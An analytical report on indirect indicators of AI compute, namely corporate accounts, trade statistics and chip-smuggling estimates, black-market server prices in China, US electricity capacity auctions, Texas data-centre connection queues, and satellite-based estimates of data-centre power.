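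Depreciation, the gradual reduction in an asset's recorded value, depends on how long a company expects the asset to last. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, saying that AI was speeding up the development of technology. The same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, and expected this to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Neither change affected how many servers the company had, so annual depreciation is a poor guide to a company's compute.

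Companies also pay for equipment before they can use it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered data-centre space. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, whether or not they are running. The delay before use can change between chip generations. Nvidia says hyperscalers put their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

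Purchase commitments extend further into the future, but they can rise without any increase in planned chip production. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory agreements, so part of the increase may reflect higher memory prices or earlier ordering rather than more chips. Nvidia expects to receive only $69 billion of the committed supplies by the end of January 2027.

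Chipmakers sometimes finance their own customers, which makes sales a weaker sign of independent demand. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's systems. By Huang's figures, 10 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $175–210 billion in sales, so its investment could have covered about half of OpenAI's payments to it. The plan was a letter of intent, not a binding contract. In November 2025, Nvidia told analysts that it does not rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue.

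Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud division mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and then rents back. A government counting hardware can still include these chips, since they exist whoever rents them. It should be more careful about using Nvidia's revenue to judge whether AI companies could afford to keep buying at the same rate, because some of the buyers' income is rent from Nvidia.

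The largest gap is that private companies do not have to publish quarterly accounts. OpenAI was private throughout 2025, so outsiders had to infer what they could about its finances from Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its own net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. This suggests OpenAI was spending heavily, but it does not show how much of the money went on compute or which models it trained.

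### Hard to falsify, but too coarse for one project

In the CF Benchmarks example, a cloud provider could raise a rental index by 7.5% at a cost of $150 an hour. Nvidia would have to invent about $8 billion of sales to inflate its latest data-centre revenue by the same percentage. Auditors would look for the customers' payments, and the invented sales might not match TSMC's sales, the hyperscalers' spending or official export figures. Moving real sales from one quarter to the next is easier, as the charges against Super Micro suggest, but the effect largely cancels out over a year.

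Accounts combine thousands of transactions, and companies choose how to group them. Nvidia reported that $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, without saying how much each hyperscaler bought. Companies can also change the groups. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns AI chips assumes that Nvidia's "hyperscalers" include Meta but that its "large cloud service providers" do not. A government that treated the two terms as equivalent could mistake a change of wording for a jump in sales.

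A single training project is small compared with Nvidia's revenue. At the rated speed used earlier to convert FLOP into GPU-hours, 50,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 74 days, and current chips are several times faster. At $40,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $2 billion, which is about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter and less than the 3% margin of error in Nvidia's revenue forecast.

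## Trade statistics and resale prices of export-controlled chips

Nvidia's accounts show how much hardware it sold, but not which country the hardware ended up in. Customs records can help show this, since traders must declare what they move across a border. But smugglers make false declarations, so it also helps to know what banned chips cost in China, where dealers sell them fairly openly.

### Where customs data come from

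Statisticians produce trade figures by adding up traders' customs declarations, which list each shipment's product code, value, quantity and country of origin or destination. Customs officers inspect only a fraction of shipments. Nearly all countries use the same six-digit product codes, and many add more digits, as the US does with its ten-digit import codes.

None of the shared codes is specific to AI hardware. Heading 8471 covers computers in general. Its subdivisions separate laptops from servers, but a server with eight B300 chips can have the same code as one that runs a company's email. World Trade Atlas, a website that charts trade data, also warns that dollar values combine price and quantity.

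Anyone who compiles a series of "AI-related" imports, as Federal Reserve staff (2026) have done, has to decide which goods to count, and the choice can change the total a lot. For March 2025, Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion, while TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) put them at $2.40 billion. Both cite Taiwan's trade administration, so they probably used different product codes.

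The US Census Bureau publishes monthly import data by ten-digit product code and country, which can be used to track servers arriving from Taiwan but not to count the AI chips inside them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records from many countries with data on domestic production. The database suggests that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

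### Early figures from Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan is home to TSMC and to Foxconn, the largest assembler of servers, and it publishes export figures within about ten days of the end of each month. In October 2026, exports of "information and communication and audio-video products", the category that includes servers, were 72.9% higher than a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Taiwan Trade Surplus Grows In October* (2026). Imports in the same category rose by 126.4%. If some of those imports were parts for servers that Taiwan then exported, the export figure includes their value.

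Holidays distort the monthly changes. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026) reports that total exports fell by 24.3% between January and February 2026, mainly because February had fewer working days. Price changes are harder to correct for. ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwan's statistics office has pointed to higher prices for memory and other components.

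South Korea is even faster, publishing figures for the first 20 days of a month within a few days. The Korea Times' *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) reported total exports of $77.4 billion, about 102% more than a year earlier. The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026) put the full-month increase at 100.2%, so the early figure was close. Early figures for individual products were less accurate. Exports of computer peripherals rose by 331% in the first 20 days, while the full-month figure for computers was 410%.

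Even the computer figure is weak evidence about AI chips, because most of its growth came from storage drives for data centres. Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) adds that the ministry does not separate high-bandwidth memory from other chips, or price increases from growth in volume. Korean chip exports were 265% higher in November than a year earlier. DRAM export prices had risen by about as much in the year to July, so higher prices could explain most of the increase.

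### What US rules allow

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025, it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted the H20 restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

As of autumn 2026, the US still banned sales of the A100, H100 and Blackwell chips to China but considered licences for the H20 and H200 case by case and imposed a 25% tariff on the H200 (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). The think tank IFP estimated that the 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s. But a licence does not guarantee a shipment. Reuters reported in April 2026 that no H200s had shipped because the two governments disagreed about the conditions (The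 Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, 2026).

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to limit this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

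The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as was already the case for about 40 other countries (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). US-headquartered buyers in the five countries are exempt but must report every month (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Those reports could give the US government a better record of chip deliveries than product codes do.

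### Comparing exporter and importer records

Malaysia attracted attention well before the new rule. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were 366% higher in March 2025 than a year earlier. TrendForce reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The US had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

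But Malaysia also had legitimate uses for the hardware. TrendForce (2025) describes a boom in data centres and server factories that Wiwynn and Super Micro run in the state of Johor. Import figures alone can't show whether the chips stayed in Malaysia, so an observer also needs to know what left.

Every export is another country's import, so the two countries' records should roughly match. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of $3.2 billion could have several innocent causes:

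- **Re-export:** importers usually record where goods were made, and exporters record where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Singapore who sells them to China, China records an import from Malaysia but Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- **Classification:** Malaysia may record a shipment as computer parts and China may record it as servers.
- **Valuation:** import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values do not. Even if these added 10%, they would explain only about $60 million of the gap.
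- **Timing:** goods can leave in one year and arrive in the next, but over a two-year period this should have little effect.

Only re-export and classification could plausibly explain most of the gap. Malaysia's records of server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would help test the re-export explanation. The value per server would also help, since a server with eight AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary one costs far less.

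Smuggling would produce the same pattern, because only the exporter has a strong reason to lie. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer there can declare them accurately. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers described as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they seized 30 more, which the shipper had called electric components (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)).

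If the whole gap between Malaysia's and China's trade figures came from smuggled eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would amount to about 85,000 chips. Malaysia publishes its figures quickly. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) came out on 20 January. A regulator could therefore repeat the comparison regularly, as long as China kept publishing its own figures.

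### What banned chips cost in China

Journalists have collected Chinese prices by asking dealers. The prices below, each for a server with eight chips, come from the Financial Times, Reuters, the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* describe the Financial Times reporting. The Reuters prices come from its April report. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* covers the Washington Post's reporting, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) covers the South China Morning Post's.

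| Date | Chip | Price in China | US price in the same report | China price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | About $300,000 (implied) | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 |
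| November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–7 |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 |

The price in China rose more than fivefold in about a year. The premium is much less certain, because the reports give different US prices for the server. The last two rows list similar Chinese prices a few weeks apart, but one implies a premium almost twice as large as the other. Differences in manufacturer and configuration may explain some of this gap. The Chinese price of one model is a better measure of change over time than the premium.

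These are also mostly asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* relays a warning that many people advertising the servers may be middlemen or scammers. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock through his channels, so some quotes may be for servers the seller cannot supply.

Prices in public purchasing records are closer to what buyers actually paid. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. But the chips were part of much larger contracts, so the price assigned to them may not be what they would have cost separately.

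Rents in China rose much less than resale prices. In April 2026, Reuters reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts. If that was for an eight-chip B300 server, it equals about $4.65 per GPU-hour, compared with $4.95 that month on Ornn's index for the slightly older B200. Chinese customers were therefore paying no more to rent than customers elsewhere, even though buying a server cost nearly twice as much in China. One likely reason is that Chinese companies could still rent abroad, which limited what rental companies in China could charge.

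The November rule largely removed that alternative. Freedom Bunker cites one reseller who said B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November. In the US, the hourly rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November.

### What the premium consists of

A smuggler who loses some servers to customs has to recover their cost from the rest. The lowest price that covers the smuggler's costs is:

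price in China = (US price + transport + margin) ÷ (1 − share seized)

Suppose a server costs $550,000 in the US, transport and false paperwork cost $20,000, the middlemen want $100,000 and customs officers seize one server in ten. The price in China would need to be about $744,000 to cover these costs. Seizures alone would raise the price to $3 million only if officers caught 78% of the servers. The two Malaysian seizures, of 102 servers in total, are not evidence of losses on that scale.

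Most of the remaining premium probably reflects scarcity and goes to whoever has stock. One trader claimed that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month. Some of this income also compensates sellers for the risk of prison, which the $100,000 margin may not cover. The lack of official service and support from Nvidia reduces the premium because it makes a smuggled server less valuable to the buyer.

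Both supply and demand contributed to the scarcity. Reuters' sources attributed the rise in early 2026 partly to a prosecution in March that disrupted smuggling. Demand was also growing quickly. Three Chinese model developers reported that token usage had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

The evidence from November points more clearly to the controls. An analyst at Goldman Sachs noticed an unusually large number of used B300 systems for sale outside China after the new rule. Chips became scarcer in China and more plentiful elsewhere, whereas a worldwide increase in demand would have raised prices in both places.

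### What a falling premium would mean

A government might take a lower premium as a sign that smuggling had increased, but other explanations would call for a different response. The table shows evidence that could help distinguish between these explanations.

| Cause of the fall | Restricted chips for sale in China | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More smuggling | More | A wider gap between exporter and importer records |
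| Weaker demand for compute | More unsold stock | Lower rents and prices for Chinese-made chips as well |
| Better Chinese chips | More unsold stock | Higher output and sales by Huawei and other Chinese makers |
| Looser licensing | Little change at first | More licences, then more legal imports |

The expectation of legal sales can lower black-market demand before any new chips arrive. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the black market had become quieter after Nvidia said the US would soon grant licences for the H20. Someone who saw only a falling price that month could have mistaken it for a sign of increased smuggling.

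Better Chinese chips are unlikely to cause a large fall in resale prices soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

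One method of estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China starts with court cases and investigative journalism. Epoch AI counted alleged diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total because some allegations may be wrong, and then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, arriving at 530,000. This estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (one of its footnotes gives 10% to 60%). For example, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

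Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accused people at Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had located only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Possibly none of the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for this.

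The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The method gave an estimate of 700,000 chips for the two years combined.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that work to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's dealer method also follows the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged the number or size of dealers, the error would affect all three estimates.

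C4ADS used individual shipment records to identify 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Their value is less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records. This figure is a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips that were explicitly named in the documents.

Nvidia disputes the importance of smuggling. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim is hard to reconcile with the cases that Epoch AI lists, one of which includes a plea deal. In 2026, Nvidia told Reuters that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because the company does not support smuggled systems, and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The lack of support probably makes large clusters harder to run, but buyers who pay $3 million for a server evidently expect it to work. Epoch AI's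 list also includes an order of 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

### Did the statistics point to the right places?

Prosecutions offer a partial check on the trade data. Taiwan's figures showed the surge in exports to Malaysia in spring 2025, about a year before the Super Micro charges. The indictment in that case alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which fits the timing of the surge.

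The amounts fit less well, because even if all those servers had gone through Malaysia, they would have been worth only 8% of Malaysia's GPU imports from January to April. Most of the surge may therefore have been legitimate, or it may have included smuggling that prosecutors have not found.

Later cases support the suspicion about the route. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that, according to the indictment, one shipment of 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur before reaching a buyer in China. These charges, like those in the Super Micro case, are still allegations.

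Prosecutions are not a fully independent test of the trade figures. Investigators may have looked at Malaysia because of those figures, and they could have missed routes that don't show up in them. A lack of charges is weak evidence that a route is free of illicit trade. Malaysia investigated one suspected case in 2025 and found no illicit trade, but its customs officers seized more than 100 AI servers the following year.

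### Who could falsify the evidence

A smuggler can keep a server out of the statistics by declaring it as "computer components." This takes little effort and has few consequences unless an officer opens the box. Noticeably changing Taiwan's or South Korea's national totals would take many false declarations, but hiding the trade between two countries in one type of product would take far fewer. Shipment records sometimes contain clues, such as the valuable shipments C4ADS found with no weight or freight cost listed and suspiciously round values.

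Resale prices are easier to distort than trade statistics. A dealer can quote any price to a journalist, and dealers with stock benefit if buyers believe that $3 million is normal. The main reports each rely on only three or four anonymous sources. Several newspapers found similar prices in November, but their reports corroborate each other only if they spoke to different dealers.

Governments can also withhold data. If China stopped publishing imports by product and country, the $3.8 billion figure would disappear and Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports would look unremarkable. It could also stop publishing the purchasing records that C4ADS used. Either decision might suggest that China had something to hide, but would not show how many chips were involved.

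Observers would then have to rely on other countries' data. They could compare Taiwan's exports to Malaysia with the number of chips running in Malaysian data centres, and investigate when many were missing. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. The electricity figures would be particularly useful because an operator that had sent its chips to China would have to explain why its data centre used so little power.

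## Electricity capacity prices and data-centre records

AI chips need a constant supply of electricity, so power records can provide evidence of chips that nobody rented out or declared at a border. Grid operators also have to arrange supply years in advance, so their records contain more information about the future than import figures do. But many of these records are for proposed data centres, and developers request power for far more data centres than they finish.

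### What a capacity auction buys

PJM operates the electricity grid across 13 states, mostly in the eastern US. It pays power station owners for the electricity they produce, and also for committing to have their stations available in a future year. An auction sets the price of these commitments. Large customers can also sell a commitment to use less power when supply is short.

PJM forecasts the year's highest demand, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. Every successful seller normally receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt (MW) per day. A power station can sell only the output PJM expects from it when the system is under the most strain, so one that often breaks down can sell less than its maximum output.

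PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) provides the prices, costs and reserves in the table. The amounts attributed to data centres come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market. Utility Dive reports Monitoring Analytics' estimate for the latest auction and a total of $29.4 billion for the last four auctions, which implies about $9.3 billion for 2025/26.

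| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Total cost | PJM's estimate of the price without a cap | Reserve bought (target) | Cost attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | 20.4% (17.7%) | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | – | 18.5% (17.8%) | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $388.57 | 18.9% (18.6%) | $7.3 billion (45%) |
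| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $529.80 | 14.9% (20%) | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $554.72 | 14.7% (20%) | $6.3 billion (38%) |

PJM's capacity price for 2025/26 was more than nine times the previous year's, partly because of data centres and partly because PJM changed how it calculates the reliable output of power stations. That change reduced the capacity that stations could sell.

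### How the monitor calculates the data-centre share

Monitoring Analytics recalculates each auction's price after removing existing and forecast data-centre demand from PJM's peak forecast, keeping the sellers' offers the same. It attributes the difference in total cost to data centres. For 2026/27, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that including data centres raised the cost by $7.27 billion, or 82.1%, from about $8.9 billion. The increase is 45% of the final cost.

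Data centres' share of the capacity cost can be much larger than their share of demand. Suppose PJM needs 133,000 MW, of which data centres account for 10,000. Sellers offer 130,000 MW at $150 per MW-day or less, and the next few thousand at $300. With data centres, PJM has to accept some of the $300 offers and pays every accepted seller that price, for a total of $39.9 million a day. Without them, it needs 123,000 MW at $150, which costs $18.5 million a day. Data centres are 7.5% of demand in this example but cause 54% of the cost.

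The result also depends on keeping supply fixed. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's shortage to both surging data-centre demand and global supply-chain problems. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists permits, siting and equipment shortages as obstacles to new power stations. If the monitor included the power stations that companies would have built without those obstacles, it would attribute less of the cost to data centres.

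The attributed cost also does not measure what data centres spend on electricity. Joe Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Industrial Info Resources that all of PJM's customers bear that cost (*Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*).

### What the price cap hides

After the price jump in 2025/26, PJM and the governor of Pennsylvania agreed on a maximum and minimum price. All three auctions since have ended at the maximum. The price fell by 2.5% in the latest auction only because the maximum was lower.

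PJM's simulations without the cap show a very different trend, with the price rising by 43% between 2026/27 and 2028/29 and the latest auction costing $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. These are rough estimates because, as PJM warns, sellers might have made different offers without the cap. The monitor's calculation for 2026/27 gives the simulation some support. It found that the cap had cut the cost by $3.2 billion, according to Utility Dive, which would make the uncapped cost 20% higher. The price in PJM's simulation is 18% higher.

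The cap also distorts the monitor's estimates of data centres' share of costs, because it holds down the cost with data centres while probably leaving the cost without them unchanged. The fall in that share from 63% to 38% over four auctions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that data centres were becoming less important. For 2028/29, the monitor's figures imply that capacity would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centres. Subtracting this from PJM's uncapped figure of $29.7 billion leaves $19.6 billion, or 66%. This calculation combines two different simulations, so it can indicate only that the monitor's share is too low, not by how much.

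When a price is capped, the quantity bought can still show a shortage. PJM bought slightly more than its target reserve for 2026/27 but fell about five percentage points below the target in each of the next two auctions. For 2028/29, it was 6,831 MW short even though it accepted 99% of the capacity on offer. A government that followed only the price would not have seen this deterioration. According to the American Public Power Association, the cap applies to four auctions, so the next price may be just as uninformative.

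### A price built on forecasts

Utility Dive reports that data centres not yet built at the time of the auction accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in capacity costs that the monitor attributed to data centres for 2027/28. The capacity price is therefore better evidence of the demand PJM expects than of how much computing is taking place.

The forecast doesn't measure AI separately either. Charles River Associates' *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (2026), a preliminary presentation for PJM, divides national data-centre demand into non-AI computing, AI training and inference (running models for users). It assumes growth before 2032 of 6% a year for non-AI computing and 10% for training, partly on the basis that public training data will keep expanding. In the forecast, total demand grows by 17% a year, so inference has to grow faster than that. A government that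 used this forecast as evidence of a shift from training to inference would be relying on these assumptions.

Power companies would find it difficult to raise the auction price deliberately. PJM tested for competition and found that its largest sellers had too much market power, so it limited the prices they could ask for capacity from existing power stations. A company that withholds a power station it should have offered also risks a federal investigation. The demand forecast may be easier to influence because it depends partly on what data-centre developers say they will build. PJM staff have suggested that large customers should post financial security for the capacity they plan to use, which would make exaggeration more expensive.

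### Texas and the 474-gigawatt queue

A developer must ask the grid operator to connect a large data centre. In Texas, the total of these requests became so large that the state could no longer use it for planning, even though the total appears to measure planned data centres directly and no price cap hides its growth.

By late July 2026, developers had asked ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to connect 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) compares the total with the grid's record demand of 91 GW. The requests were about 23 times the total capacity of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers worldwide.

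On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection. ERCOT paused its first group study of large projects, called Batch Zero, and stopped allowing data centres of 75 MW or more to start up. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that a separate pause on environmental permits ran from September to November. *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. The audit reports are due on 10 December.

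Many of the requests were speculative. According to HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), both ERCOT and data-centre companies said that many projects lacked financing or a committed tenant. The number of requests had prevented ERCOT from issuing demand forecasts.

Developers have good reasons to apply before they have a firm plan. A place in the queue can help attract a tenant, and a developer that applies at several sites can build at whichever gets power first. Several developers may also compete for the same tenant, so the queue may contain several data centres when the tenant needs only one.

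ERCOT's own sorting in September shows how much the total can mislead:

| Category | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier of Batch Zero, conditionally accepted | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier, for further study | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Only 13% of this capacity was in the top tier. The three categories total 496.5 GW, more than the whole queue in July, but they include far fewer projects than the 1,800 in that queue. The queue may have grown, or ERCOT may have counted projects differently. Exclusion from Batch Zero doesn't prove that a project was speculative.

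### How deposits change the number

Most large projects had to provide security of $50,000 per MW by 24 July to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back 20% of what was left.

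Suppose a developer wants to build one 1,000 MW data centre and requests the full 1,000 MW at each of five sites. The queue then overstates its plans by 4,000 MW. If requests are free, this costs the developer nothing. With the deposit, the developer must put down $50 million per request, and abandoning four of them would cost it about $160 million under the draft rules.

Having to pay $160 million may not deter a hyperscaler. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the payment is only 0.4% of the cost and could be worth making to avoid a long delay. A speculator without a tenant has more to lose. If it has a one-in-ten chance of finding one and would otherwise forfeit $40 million, the tenant would have to bring in more than $360 million in profit to make the request worthwhile. Deposits should therefore be more effective at removing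 speculators than duplicate requests from rich companies.

If Texas refunded more of the deposit, speculators would leave the queue sooner, but filing new speculative requests would also be cheaper. The state could offer generous refunds once, to clear the existing queue, and then keep most of the deposit of later applicants who withdraw.

Disclosure can help identify duplicate requests. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. That would help ERCOT count a developer's requests for five Texas sites as one project, but it would not reveal a sixth request in Ohio or another developer's bid for the same tenant.

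### How Epoch AI estimates what exists

Epoch AI avoids most speculation by including a planned data centre only after construction has begun. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and identifies them by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Repeated images show when a developer clears the land, puts on the roof and installs the cooling.

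The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers can use, because nearly all of that power becomes heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, size and number of fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the maximum power of the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Building permits and air-quality permits provide a check on the estimates, since developers need permission for diesel generators. For one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

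Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where it could compare its cooling estimates with other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but it had adjusted the model using those same references, so this is not an independent test. Errors can be much larger if Epoch AI misidentifies the equipment. It once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

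The data-centre records are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database contained 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database may miss small sites, and some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells access to a similar model but does not publish it.

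### From megawatts to chips at Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis is a good test because the company later disclosed chip numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated from the cooling equipment that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power in June 2026.

The figure for power per chip comes from a SpaceX stock-market filing, which describes one cluster of 110,000 chips using 210 MW and another of the same size using 220 MW. That is 1.91 to 2.0 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including the rest of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 2.18 to 2.28 kW.

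| Step | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, 850 MW divided or multiplied by 1.4 | 607 MW | 1,190 MW |
| Power per chip | 2.28 kW | 2.18 kW |
| Chips | 270,000 | 550,000 |

Without the factor of 1.4, the result would be 370,000 to 390,000 chips. The filing lists at least 440,000, including a later expansion that Epoch AI believes was complete by June. The satellite estimate was too low, but the true number is well within the range calculated with the factor. Epoch AI's published figure for the site, 946 MW, is higher and consistent with the filing. Converting that figure back into chips would mostly reproduce what the company had disclosed.

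An earlier estimate is a better test because it came before the filing. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) counted 119 cooling units on the site and inferred about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 chips. The filing gave 110,000 chips and 210 MW for the first cluster. Elon Musk's public posts about the project may have helped SemiAnalysis, but the cooling count didn't depend on them.

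Satellite images can also expose exaggeration. In January 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the site had only 350 MW of cooling. The claimed 1 gigawatt is nearly three times that figure, a gap far larger than Epoch AI's usual error. The images are not precise enough to distinguish 350 MW from 400 MW.

### What power data cannot show

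Estimating a data centre's compute from its power capacity requires knowing which chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The site has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of the compute, because Huawei's chips perform less computation per watt. An observer who assumed that Horinger contained Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.5.

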